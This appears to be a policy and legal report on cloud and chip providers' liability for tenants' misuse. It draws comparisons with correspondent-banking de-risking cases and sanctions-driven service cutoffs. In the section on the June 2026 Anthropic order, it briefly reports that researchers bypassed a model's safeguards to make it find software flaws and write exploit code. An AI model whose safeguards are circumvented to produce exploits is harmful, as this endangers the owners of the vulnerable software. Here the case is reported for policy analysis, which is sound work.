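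FitzGerald (2026), in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, writes that the Coyote ruling, taken at face value, "eviscerates" the European safe harbor. Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, warns of unintended harm to freedom of expression. The law firm Linklaters thinks the court might rule differently under the DSA, which imposes many new duties in return for protection from liability.

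Companies that rent out chips face less risk than social networks. A managed platform also uses an algorithm to decide whose job runs first, but it normally sorts jobs by price or arrival time and broadcasts nothing. According to the law firm De Bandt, the court was concerned with algorithms that serve the interests of the operator or its service. A job scheduler also serves those interests, so a plaintiff could at least try the argument. A provider that publishes tenants' models in a catalog and promotes some above others would be much closer to Coyote.

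### Computing providers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties according to what a company does with an AI system or model. Under the definitions reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a provider develops a system or model, a deployer uses a system in its work, and importers and distributors bring systems to the EU market. A company that only rents out chips has none of these roles. The act does not require it to identify tenants or report their training runs, and it leaves the DSA's liability rules unchanged.

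A reseller can take on duties by changing its product. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that becomes the provider of an AI system by building somebody else's model into a chatbot and selling it under its own brand. A tenant can also become the provider of a model by modifying an existing one. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU AI Office's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The run in the invented case took about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, so it would exceed that threshold for any original trained with less than about 5.4 × 10^24. The cloud provider could estimate the size of the modification from its billing records, but has no duty to do so.

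Some obligations reach computing companies through contracts. Houthoff's *AI Act* notes that developers of the most powerful models must secure the infrastructure as well as the model, so a developer that rents its chips will demand security promises from its cloud provider. Companies that supply tools or services for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. It is debatable whether computing power alone counts as such a service.

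CERRE (2025), a Brussels research institute, writes that the act "barely contemplates" cloud and model platforms as intermediaries, although they could be pivotal in monitoring risk and sharing information. The act covers a cloud provider that sells its own model, but the law on misuse is unsettled even in that case. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asks what an AI provider must do to show that a customer's use was unauthorized, since official guidance suggests that restrictions in the terms of use may not be enough.

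### Product liability after December 9, 2026

A new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), it covers damage to individuals, not companies, from products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Chips already on the EU market by then generally stay under the 1985 rules.

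| What a company supplies | Position under the new directive |
|---|---|
| Chip or server | A product |
| Operating system or AI software | A product, even if customers only use it online; free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt |
| Online service that a product needs in order to work | A component, if the product's maker included or approved it |
| Bare rented machine | Probably a service outside the directive, unless it is such a component |

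The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers death, injury, damage to property (unless it is used only for work), and the loss or corruption of data that is never used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the cheated pensioners could not claim under it. The hospitals in the invented case could not claim either, because they are organizations.

A patient harmed by a canceled operation might have a claim, but probably not against the chipmaker. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A chip is not defective just because it correctly runs a criminal's program. The patient would have a better case against the maker of the hospital's software if a security flaw made it defective and let the attackers in.

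That software maker couldn't reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the attackers. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when the act and a defect together cause the damage. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce it.

The same rule could make a chipmaker pay for a tenant's misconduct. Suppose a flaw in a new chip lets a tenant erase photos that families have stored with another tenant, a backup service. Families who lose their only copies could claim from the chipmaker, even though a tenant erased them. The backup company could not claim, and neither could a family that can restore its photos at no cost. The chipmaker could try to recover the money under national law from the tenant who erased the photos.

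## Banks and their customers' customers: fines and lost accounts

European law mostly does not hold a hosting company liable for its customers' conduct until somebody reports a problem. Banks have a stricter duty: they must look for signs of crime among their customers and report what they find. American authorities have collected billions of dollars from banks that did not. Some of the largest penalties concerned the customers of other banks, which held accounts at the penalized bank.

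Suppose a furniture maker in Bosnia buys $40,000 of oak from a sawmill in Oregon. The furniture maker's bank has no direct access to the American payment system, but it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. It takes the money from the furniture maker and sends a payment instruction to the New York bank over SWIFT, the messaging network most banks use for foreign payments. The New York bank deducts $40,000 from the Bosnian bank's dollar account and passes it to the sawmill's bank. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the New York bank is the correspondent and the Bosnian bank is the respondent. The New York bank has no direct dealings with the furniture maker.

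A village savings bank with no account in New York might lengthen the chain by paying through the Bosnian bank, a practice bankers call nesting. Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, a speech for the Bank for International Settlements, explained that each bank in the chain does its own checks for sanctions and money laundering, which adds cost and delay.

### The AI chain compared

The parties to the oak payment correspond roughly to those in the AI supply chain.

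| Payment | AI computing | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar payment system | Chips | A bank needs access for every payment; a chip keeps working after the sale |
| New York bank | Cloud provider | The bank can read the payment message; the provider often can't read the tenant's work |
| Bosnian bank | Reseller | The bank has a license and a supervisor; a reseller usually has neither |
| Furniture maker | Tenant | The furniture maker instructs its own bank; the tenant logs in to the machines |
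| Whoever controls the furniture maker | End user | Little difference, since either can hide behind a shell company |

The comparison is weakest on what the company in the middle can see. A payment normally carries the amount and the names of the sender and recipient, so software in New York can compare the names with a sanctions list before any money moves. Chip-hours are a fair equivalent of the amount, but a computing job need not carry the tenant's name and has nothing that corresponds to the recipient's. Even a complete payment message doesn't prove what the money is for, because a false invoice for oak looks much like a real one.

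The tenant also has direct access, which makes a payable-through account the closest banking equivalent. These accounts let the respondent's customers draw on the correspondent's account themselves. International standards are stricter for them, requiring the correspondent to satisfy itself that the respondent has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. A tenant who logs in to 1,024 chips through a reseller is more like those customers than like the furniture maker, so anyone borrowing banking rules for AI computing should probably start with the stricter ones.

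A cloud provider that discovers a fraud on the twentieth day of a sixty-day rental can still prevent two-thirds of the computing. That is a clear advantage over banks, which have usually lost the money if they discover a fraud the day after a payment.

### HSBC and BNP Paribas

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, about $1.9 billion in total. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, much of the trouble came through a correspondent account that HSBC's American bank held for HSBC Mexico, another company in the same group. From 2006 to 2009 the American bank put Mexico in its lowest risk category, and as a result failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Drug traffickers were depositing hundreds of thousands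 of dollars in cash a day in Mexican accounts, and at least $881 million of drug money passed through the American bank.

The parent company knew the Mexican bank's controls were weak but did not tell its American subsidiary. It also allowed about $660 million in payments that broke US sanctions. Group companies worked with sanctioned customers to put notes such as "do not mention our name in NY" in payment messages.

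Prosecutors charged HSBC with willfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and to check its foreign correspondent affiliates. Neither charge required them to show that anyone in New York knew about a particular trafficker. A bank gains much less from not looking under such a rule, because the failure to look is itself the offense.

HSBC avoided a conviction because the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution for five years if the bank reformed. The Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case* quotes the senior prosecutor Lanny Breuer: "Our goal is not to bring HSBC down." Officials had considered the damage a prosecution might do to the wider economy.

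In June 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion for moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank deleted references to Cuban customers from payment messages that American filters had blocked, then resubmitted the payments as a lump sum.

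To clear dollars for Sudanese banks, BNP Paribas used what prosecutors called "satellite banks". A compliance officer warned colleagues in 2005 that nine Arab banks seemed to use their accounts at BNP Paribas only for this purpose. An American bank looking at one of these payments would have seen a respectable French bank acting for an Arab one. A Chinese developer could similarly use a reseller that has no other customers.

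New York's banking regulator also required 13 employees to leave BNP Paribas and suspended the bank's dollar clearing for a year in the business lines at fault. For an international bank, losing dollar clearing is similar to a cloud provider losing access to American chips. The bank was also unprepared for the size of the penalty, which exceeded its net profit for 2013. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) notes that the bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for litigation.

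HSBC ignored obvious danger, and BNP Paribas carried on after its own lawyers told it that its conduct was illegal. Neither was an honest bank fooled by a customer's customer, so a careful bank could reasonably have decided that it had little to fear. But BNP Paribas forfeited roughly the full value of the payments, although a bank earns only a small fee for making them. The case also showed that American authorities could penalize a French bank for its business with Sudan once the dollars passed through New York.

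The penalties seem to have done some good. Borchert and colleagues write that sanctions violations appear to have fallen since the BNP Paribas case, although fines for breaking money-laundering rules have kept rising.

### Barclays and Dahabshiil

In May 2013, five months after the HSBC settlement, Barclays told well over a hundred money transfer companies in Britain that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia. Somalia had hardly any banks with working foreign connections, and money from relatives abroad makes up about a quarter of its economy.

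A money transfer company takes small sums from many people and typically moves them in bulk. Barclays might see a large transfer in Dahabshiil's name, but not the $200 a nurse in London was sending her mother in Hargeisa. This is closer to a cloud provider's position than the oak payment is, because the individual names stay with the transfer company.

Barclays said that some money-transfer companies lacked proper checks and could unwittingly help money launderers and terrorists. It did not accuse Dahabshiil of a crime. Its worry about the industry was reasonable, but a court could learn little from it about Dahabshiil's own controls.

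English law generally lets a bank close a company's account if it gives notice, so Dahabshiil sued under competition law. It argued that Barclays dominated the market for serving money transfer companies because other large banks had already left, and that Barclays was abusing its position. In November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until trial. The judge found that the question was serious enough to try and that closing the account in the meantime could do harm that damages would not repair, but he did not decide whether Barclays had broken the law.

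Barclays and Dahabshiil settled in April 2014, and Dahabshiil had until that autumn to move to other arrangements. The injunction gave it time, but only because Barclays was nearly the last bank in the market. If ten banks had each refused Dahabshiil for the same reason, perhaps none would have been dominant, and Dahabshiil would have had a weaker case despite being worse off. An AI start-up that every small cloud provider turns away would have the same difficulty.

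### How many relationships disappeared

World Bank (2015) surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large banks and 170 smaller ones to find out whether cases like Dahabshiil's were part of a wider retreat by banks. About half of the authorities and three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in correspondent relationships.

SWIFT messages give a more exact measure. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, published yearly counts of "active correspondents", meaning banks that exchanged payment messages with banks in another country. A bank with partners in both Bosnia and Croatia counts twice. The table shows the changes CPMI (2023) reported in the number of counterparties abroad.

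| Region | All currencies, 2011–22 | Dollar payments, 2011–22 | All currencies, 2022 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% | −4.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% | −49.9% | −5.9% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% | −1.7% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% | −2.8% |
| Rest of Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% | −3.3% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | −2.3% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% | −4.9% |

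Small places suffered the most. Melanesia, which includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea, lost 63 percent of its banking relationships and 76 percent of those for dollar payments. The Caribbean lost 52 percent. Micronesia had only 23 relationships left in 2022, so losing one more large bank could matter a great deal.

Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the loss of banking relationships rarely cut off access completely and that most countries could still send payments through longer chains. The value of payments kept growing while the number of relationships fell. Even in 2020, a pandemic year, payment value rose 7 percent while relationships fell 4 percent (Bank for International Settlements, 2021).

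Longer chains may make payments more expensive. Rice and von Peter found higher costs in countries with fewer correspondents, but little evidence that costs were rising over time. Smets put the average charge for sending $200 abroad at 6.5 percent, or $13, in early 2025. Fees for sending money within a country are usually well below 1 percent, and the higher cost of sending it abroad is hard on migrants' families.

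### What happened to exporters

Borchert and colleagues studied whether firms lost business when local banks lost correspondents, which a count of banking relationships cannot show. Their study covered Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They asked local banks when they had lost correspondents, then compared exporters near the affected banks with exporters elsewhere in the same country and industry that were similar in size, productivity and earlier exports. The matched sample had 23,751 firms.

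The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed, not just their final levels. If exports fell by 10 percent in affected towns and 4 percent in similar unaffected towns, the estimated effect is about 6 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researchers found no systematic difference between the groups before the banks lost their correspondents, which makes this assumption more believable but does not prove it.

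A later version links each firm directly to its main bank. Borchert and De Haas summarize the results in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). When a firm's bank lost a correspondent, the chance that the firm kept exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points in the short term and 19.8 points after four years. By then, affected firms' export revenue was 57 percent lower than that of similar firms. Small, young firms and those whose banks had few correspondents to begin with were hurt most.

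Some firms made up part of the loss by selling more at home, while others dismissed workers. Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, in a version of the paper forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, add that some firms closed. They also looked at trade by industry in 17 countries. Where many correspondent banks had left, export growth was 8 percentage points lower and import growth 24 points lower than where few or none had.

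These effects are perhaps surprisingly large for the loss of a single banking relationship. The 2023 version used information from just 23 local banks to estimate effects on thousands of firms, so an unrelated problem at a few of those banks could have distorted the estimate. The researchers controlled for the local banks' strength and lending, which reduces this risk. A World Bank study of eight emerging economies, cited by Rice and von Peter, found only limited effects on whole economies. Both findings can be right, because a country's total trade can remain steady while its smaller exporters lose their foreign customers.

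Banks that lost correspondents did not always find good replacements. Borchert, de Haas and colleagues (2021) surveyed 93 local banks for *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* and found that Russian and Austrian partners had filled only part of the gap. In 2022, the United States and its allies sanctioned several of Russia's largest banks. Stricter enforcement had pushed some banks toward partners riskier than the ones they lost.

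### Fear of fines and other explanations

The timing partly supports the view that fines drove banks away. Eastern Europe lost 0.5 percent of its correspondents in 2012, 3.7 percent in 2015 and 5.9 percent in 2017. Borchert and colleagues found that concentration in the business was roughly stable until 2014, then rose steadily. But the number of correspondents was already falling in every region in 2012, before either of the two big penalties could have had much effect.

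Dollar relationships also fell faster than relationships overall in every region except Northern America, as one would expect if banks feared American authorities. But in four of Africa's five subregions, banks lost a larger share of their euro correspondents than of their dollar correspondents, which complicates that explanation. In eastern Africa the losses were 55 percent for euros and 44 percent for dollars.

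Sometimes a regulator directly caused the closures. In August 2014 New York's banking regulator required Standard Chartered to drop high-risk clients in parts of its business in the United Arab Emirates. The South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking* describes how thousands of small businesses there received letters saying their accounts would close within a month. A bank under such an order has no incentive to spend weeks checking which small businesses are honest.

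Banks themselves more often cite business reasons. In a 2017 survey reported by Rice and von Peter, about 40 percent of banks gave a change of strategy as a reason for ending relationships, and about a third said relationships were no longer profitable or cost-effective. About 22 percent of correspondent banks had ended relationships because of compliance or reputation. Borchert and colleagues surveyed local banks on the other side of these relationships. Of the 91 that replied, 37 percent said the business no longer justified the cost of the extra checks, 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement, and only 3 percent mentioned weaker demand from customers.

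Both groups had reasons to slant their answers. A large bank would rather call a closure strategic than admit that it feared prosecutors, and a local bank would prefer to blame foreign regulators instead of its own weak controls.

Mergers explain little of the loss of correspondent banks. Rice and von Peter point out that most mergers between major banks happened before 2012. How far each country's banking had become concentrated in three banks explained about 5 percent of the differences between countries, and had no clear effect once they controlled for other causes. CPMI's figures show that Bangladesh lost 30 percent of its foreign correspondents even though its number of local banks grew by 28 percent and the value of its payments roughly quadrupled. Neither mergers nor weak demand in Bangladesh can account for that loss.

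Real crime risk explains more. Countries repeatedly listed as high-risk by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international money-laundering standards, lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondent banks. Corrupt countries also lost more. To that extent, the retreat was an intended result of the rules, although honest banks in corrupt countries lost their accounts too. More years under US sanctions did not have the expected effect of increasing these losses, and South Sudan even gained correspondents. Fear of fines alone can't easily explain this, since the whole case against BNP Paribas was based on sanctions.

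It is difficult to tell whether a bank closed an account because it feared a fine or because the account was unprofitable, since fear of fines can lead a bank to spend more on checks. Suppose the New York bank earns $20 on each payment and the Bosnian bank sends 5,000 payments a year, which brings in $100,000. If checking the Bosnian bank costs $40,000 a year and everything else costs $30,000, the account makes $30,000. If the New York bank doubles its spending on checks after seeing what happened to BNP Paribas, the account loses $10,000 a year. The New York bank can then truthfully say that it closed the account because the account was unprofitable. A respondent that sends 50,000 payments a year would keep its account, since the cost of checking a respondent doesn't rise in proportion to its payments.

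Low profits made small accounts vulnerable, and stricter enforcement made many of them unprofitable. This explanation seems to fit the evidence best, because it accounts for why the smallest markets lost the most relationships while total payments grew, and why so many banks blamed the cost of compliance checks. The data do not show how much each factor contributed.

### Whether a bank must check its customers' customers

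After these cases, many bankers believed that they had to know their customers' customers. In August 2016 the US Treasury and the federal banking regulators issued a joint statement to correct them, writing that American rules contained "no general requirement" for a bank to investigate a foreign bank's customers. FATF took the same position in October. The US agencies also said that banks corrected about 95 percent of the compliance failings that officials found, and faced no penalty for them.

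Correspondents still had to understand what kind of business a respondent did, judge its controls and watch its payments for anything out of character. If a Bosnian bank that usually sends payments for timber sends $3 million for gold, its New York correspondent should ask about the payment and may have to ask about the customer. It doesn't have to collect documents on every customer of the Bosnian bank.

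The statements helped less than they could have because they did not guarantee protection to banks that followed them. Such a bank could still miss the gold payment and have to persuade a prosecutor that its monitoring had been adequate, a risk it could remove by closing the account.

A cloud provider near the threshold in the November 2026 export rule has to do more than a correspondent bank, because it needs to know who owns the large tenants that buy through its reseller.

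American banking law offers one idea for dealing with records held abroad. Since 2001, the Treasury and the attorney general have been able to demand a foreign bank's records about its correspondent account in the United States, even if the records are in another country. If the foreign bank refuses, they can order the American bank that holds the account to close it within ten business days. In 2021 Congress extended the power to records about any account at the foreign bank.

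Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud resellers included no similar power. With one, a Malaysian reseller could keep its customer list private from the American provider until investigators had reason to ask for a name, and it would lose its machines only if it refused. But Malaysian privacy law might forbid it to answer, and its lawful tenants would then lose service because of a conflict between two governments.

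### Attempts to bring correspondents back

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, began a four-point plan in November 2015. It set out to measure the decline, clarify what regulators expected, help affected countries improve their controls, and make checks on respondents easier. Three years later, FSB (2018) still called access "a critical issue in some regions".

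In April 2023 the US Treasury published a de-risking strategy that Congress had requested. The Treasury named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions, but noted that compliance costs affect profitability. It recommended more consistent training for bank examiners, possible notice periods before banks close accounts, and rules that would let banks put less effort into low-risk customers. The proposals were sensible responses to high costs, but the strategy itself did not change any bank's legal duties.

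In June 2025 FATF agreed on more standardized sender and recipient details for cross-border payments above $1,000, and countries should adopt them by the end of 2030. Smets describes Project Mandala, an experiment in which the sender's bank runs the required checks once and attaches a proof that other banks can verify. Project members have tested it for sanctions and capital controls. A reseller could in principle provide a similar proof of who owns a tenant, but it would be only as reliable as the documents behind it.

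FATF also revised its standards in February 2025 to stress that checks should be proportionate to risk and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. In August 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to stop supervising banks on the basis of possible damage to their reputations, and to look for banks that had refused customers for political or religious reasons. The order mainly addressed Americans' complaints and did not give a bank in Bosnia the right to a dollar account. Since April 2026, British payment companies have generally had to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing many kinds of new account, with exceptions for suspected crime. A similar rule would have given Dahabshiil time without a lawsuit, but it would not have given it a permanent account.

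American banks now get conflicting signals. *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say 'no', safely* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) calls the ability to turn a customer away a "political football". The same month, *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported that banks had abruptly closed more than 20,000 consumers' accounts in recent months. Experts thought the banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies. If so, an order against unfair closures did little to reassure banks that feared trouble from another part of the same government.

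Cryptocurrency has become the main worry in business accounts. In August, *Banks are derisking balance sheets, cutting crypto, exclusive survey finds* (Ryan, 2026) reported that digital assets were the largest area of concern for institutions trying to reduce their exposure. In November, *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure* (PYMNTS, 2026) described advice from federal examiners on how banks can tell whether a foreign correspondent is giving other institutions access to its account. The advice gives banks another reason to ask who is behind a respondent, and it is consistent with the 2016 statement, which never excused them from watching for nesting.

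### Whether the decline has stopped

The decline continued through 2022, when every region lost correspondents, although each lost a smaller share than in 2020. CPMI ended its annual review with the 2022 data, having fulfilled its commitment to the FSB. The trade publication Trade Treasury Payments says the decline slowed further through 2024 and 2025, but no official yearly count confirms this. In October 2025, Smets spoke of a "sustained decline" using figures that ended in 2022.

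The 2016 statements did not produce a visible recovery. In six of the seven regions, correspondents disappeared faster in 2017 than in 2016. The decline might have been worse without the statements, and banks may have needed time to change their policies. But the officials had left the penalties and most of the cost of checks in place, so a bank that had been losing money on a small respondent had little reason to take it back.

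Central Asia, however, regained some correspondents in 2022. The number receiving payments from the region rose by 14 percent overall, 18 percent for dollars and 35 percent for euros. Russia invaded Ukraine that year, and much trade with Russia began to pass through its neighbors. If this trade caused the increase, banks were adding relationships in a region where the risk of breaking sanctions was growing, presumably because there was now enough business to pay for the checks.

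## Lawful customers cut off: Nayara Energy in 2025 and Claude users in 2026

Dahabshiil had more than a year to find new arrangements after Barclays decided to drop it. Customers of cloud and AI companies can lose service much faster. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy within days of the EU imposing sanctions on it. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models from every customer within hours of receiving a US government order about foreign nationals. Nobody had accused Nayara, or the great majority of Claude users, of misusing the services.

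### Microsoft and Nayara

Nayara runs a refinery in Gujarat that processes 400,000 barrels a day. According to S&P Global, the company has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and about 7 percent of its fuel stations. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. The EU announced sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, because it refines Russian crude and so works in an industry that helps finance the Russian government.

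News reports differ on when Microsoft suspended Nayara's services. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites a Reuters account pointing to July 22, while Outlook Business' *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* puts the suspension in the following week. The earlier date fits better, since Nayara had already turned to Rediff for email by July 28. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Rediff could carry new messages but not recover old ones. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to software with "fully paid-up licences".

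Nayara also cut production that month, mainly for reasons other than the lost email. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for a temporary order under India's arbitration law. On July 28 the judge summoned Microsoft to a hearing on July 30 but did not order it to restore the service, according to the court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). Microsoft restored the service before that hearing. The court then closed the case, left all arguments open and allowed Nayara to file again. On August 6 the court added that Nayara could send its grievances to Microsoft, which had to address them.

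The court never decided whether Microsoft had broken the contract, though Nayara claimed that the case ended in its favor and the headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) agrees. The lawsuit may still have hurried Microsoft, which gave way soon afterward.

### Whether EU law required the suspension

The EU forbids making funds or "economic resources" available to a company on its sanctions list. An order in a later case, Bansal's *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited* (2025), quotes the regulation, which binds everyone within the EU, EU citizens and companies anywhere in the world, and other companies for business they do at least partly in the EU. Microsoft is American, and Nayara's contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, but the ban could still have applied if, for example, a Microsoft data center in Ireland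 or a French engineer helped run Nayara's accounts. Neither company has published enough about the service to settle this.

It is also unclear whether email is an economic resource, which the regulation defines as an asset that can be used to obtain funds, goods or services. Nayara could hardly exchange its mailboxes for any of these. But the European Commission's *Asset freeze and prohibition to make funds and economic resources available* (2023) interprets the term broadly, including work for a company that a listed person owns if the work helps the listed person obtain funds, goods or services. Email might meet that test too, since a refiner uses it to sell fuel.

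WorldECR notes that no American or Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service. Microsoft restored service while Nayara was still on the EU's list, and said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. Apparently, either Microsoft or the officials it spoke to had concluded that the law allowed at least some service. Microsoft probably went further than the law required, though it had some reason to worry.

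The regulation makes refusing a customer safer than serving one. A company that withholds something because it believes in good faith that the regulation requires it is not liable unless it was negligent. One that wrongly keeps serving a listed customer can face prosecution. Suppose a provider makes $1 million a year from a customer and sees a 1 percent chance that serving it will lead to $200 million in fines and lost business. The expected loss is $2 million, so the provider is better off dropping the customer, even though the service is 99 percent likely to be lawful. Banks made similar calculations when they closed accounts, and Nvidia's reported 51 percent rule also excludes buyers who break no law.

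### SAP and the response in India

The German software company SAP had less choice, because EU law clearly binds it. On July 24 its Indian subsidiary told Nayara that it could no longer provide support for software Nayara had licensed. In September Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to restore that support, partly because it had to adapt to new tax rules. Nayara argued that two Indian companies had made the contract under Indian law.

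SAP India replied that the support depended on its German parent and that it could face criminal penalties in Germany. It also cited a 2025 amendment that requires EU companies to use their "best efforts" to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions. The contract excluded liability if trade sanctions prevented access. Justice Amit Bansal refused to order immediate restoration before SAP filed its reply. According to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*, the case was still pending in March 2026.

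Nayara publicly called Microsoft's decision a threat to India's energy supply. Bloomberg's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025) reported that government support had helped its operations and sales recover by late September, and that State Bank of India was working on payments in local currency. A small Indian company on the same sanctions list could have made the same legal arguments, but it probably would not have had that help.

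### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

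The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export license. It covered anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries would use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

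Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud, had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself, S&P Global (2026) reported.

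Commerce's legal authority was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 sees an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide. In its November chip rule, BIS avoided deciding whether access is an export.

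### Why everyone lost access

On June 12, Anthropic said only that it had to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance". On June 30, it added that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". S&P Global gives a similar explanation. Including Americans in the cutoff also put more pressure on the government, but nothing published suggests that Anthropic did it for that reason.

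The deadline mattered as much as the missing checks. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly ninety minutes to comply, though the law firm represented a customer that sued over the order and so had reason to stress the haste. An internet address shows roughly where people are but not their nationality. A German tourist and an American senator, for example, may use the same hotel Wi-Fi in Washington. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one company's staff may come from twenty countries. Anthropic could have asked companies to certify that only citizens and permanent residents would use the models if it had been given a month's notice, but it could not have done so in an evening.

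Customers kept their accounts and access to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most lost much less than Nayara did. But customers who used the affected models through another company also lost access to them. According to LBC, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". A judge might have doubted this claim because the model was public for only three days. The same order would do far more harm if it covered a model that a hospital had spent a year testing on patient records.

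### How access returned

Commerce first dropped the nationality test for selected customers. On June 26, it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because it had few users and officials could approve them by name.

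Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nearly nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used. It stops more than 99 percent of such attempts but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. This is a milder kind of over-compliance, since a lawful programmer loses some of Fable 5's answers but keeps the service.

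When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to include limited use of the model in paid plans only until July 7, then charge for it separately. After complaints, Anthropic extended that period to July 12, according to Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026).

### Whether identity checks would have helped

Microsoft needed a clear statement of which services it could still provide to Nayara. More identity checks would not have helped, because Microsoft knew who its customer was and SAP had matched Nayara to the sanctions list from public information.

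Checks could have spared only the Claude users whom the order did not cover. Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 users can prove that they are American citizens or permanent residents. Even with perfect checks, the other 700 would still lose the model. An order limited to military intelligence users in a few countries would have spared far more people. Commerce may have feared that military intelligence users would hide behind front companies, but they could also hide behind a stolen American account.

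Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking the citizenship of 100 million of them would cost $3.9 billion at the $39 per account that Commerce assumed in its 2024 proposal. Software could do it for much less, but users would have to provide passports, birth certificates or immigration papers, because an ordinary driver's license usually doesn't prove citizenship.

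Privacy is a bigger objection, since people ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Anthropic required Fable 5 data to be kept for thirty days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If it also held users' identity papers, a thief or an official with a court order could match a month of questions to a person's name and immigration status. A separate company could check the papers and tell Anthropic only whether the user passed. That would limit the damage from a leak, though the company would still hold the papers.

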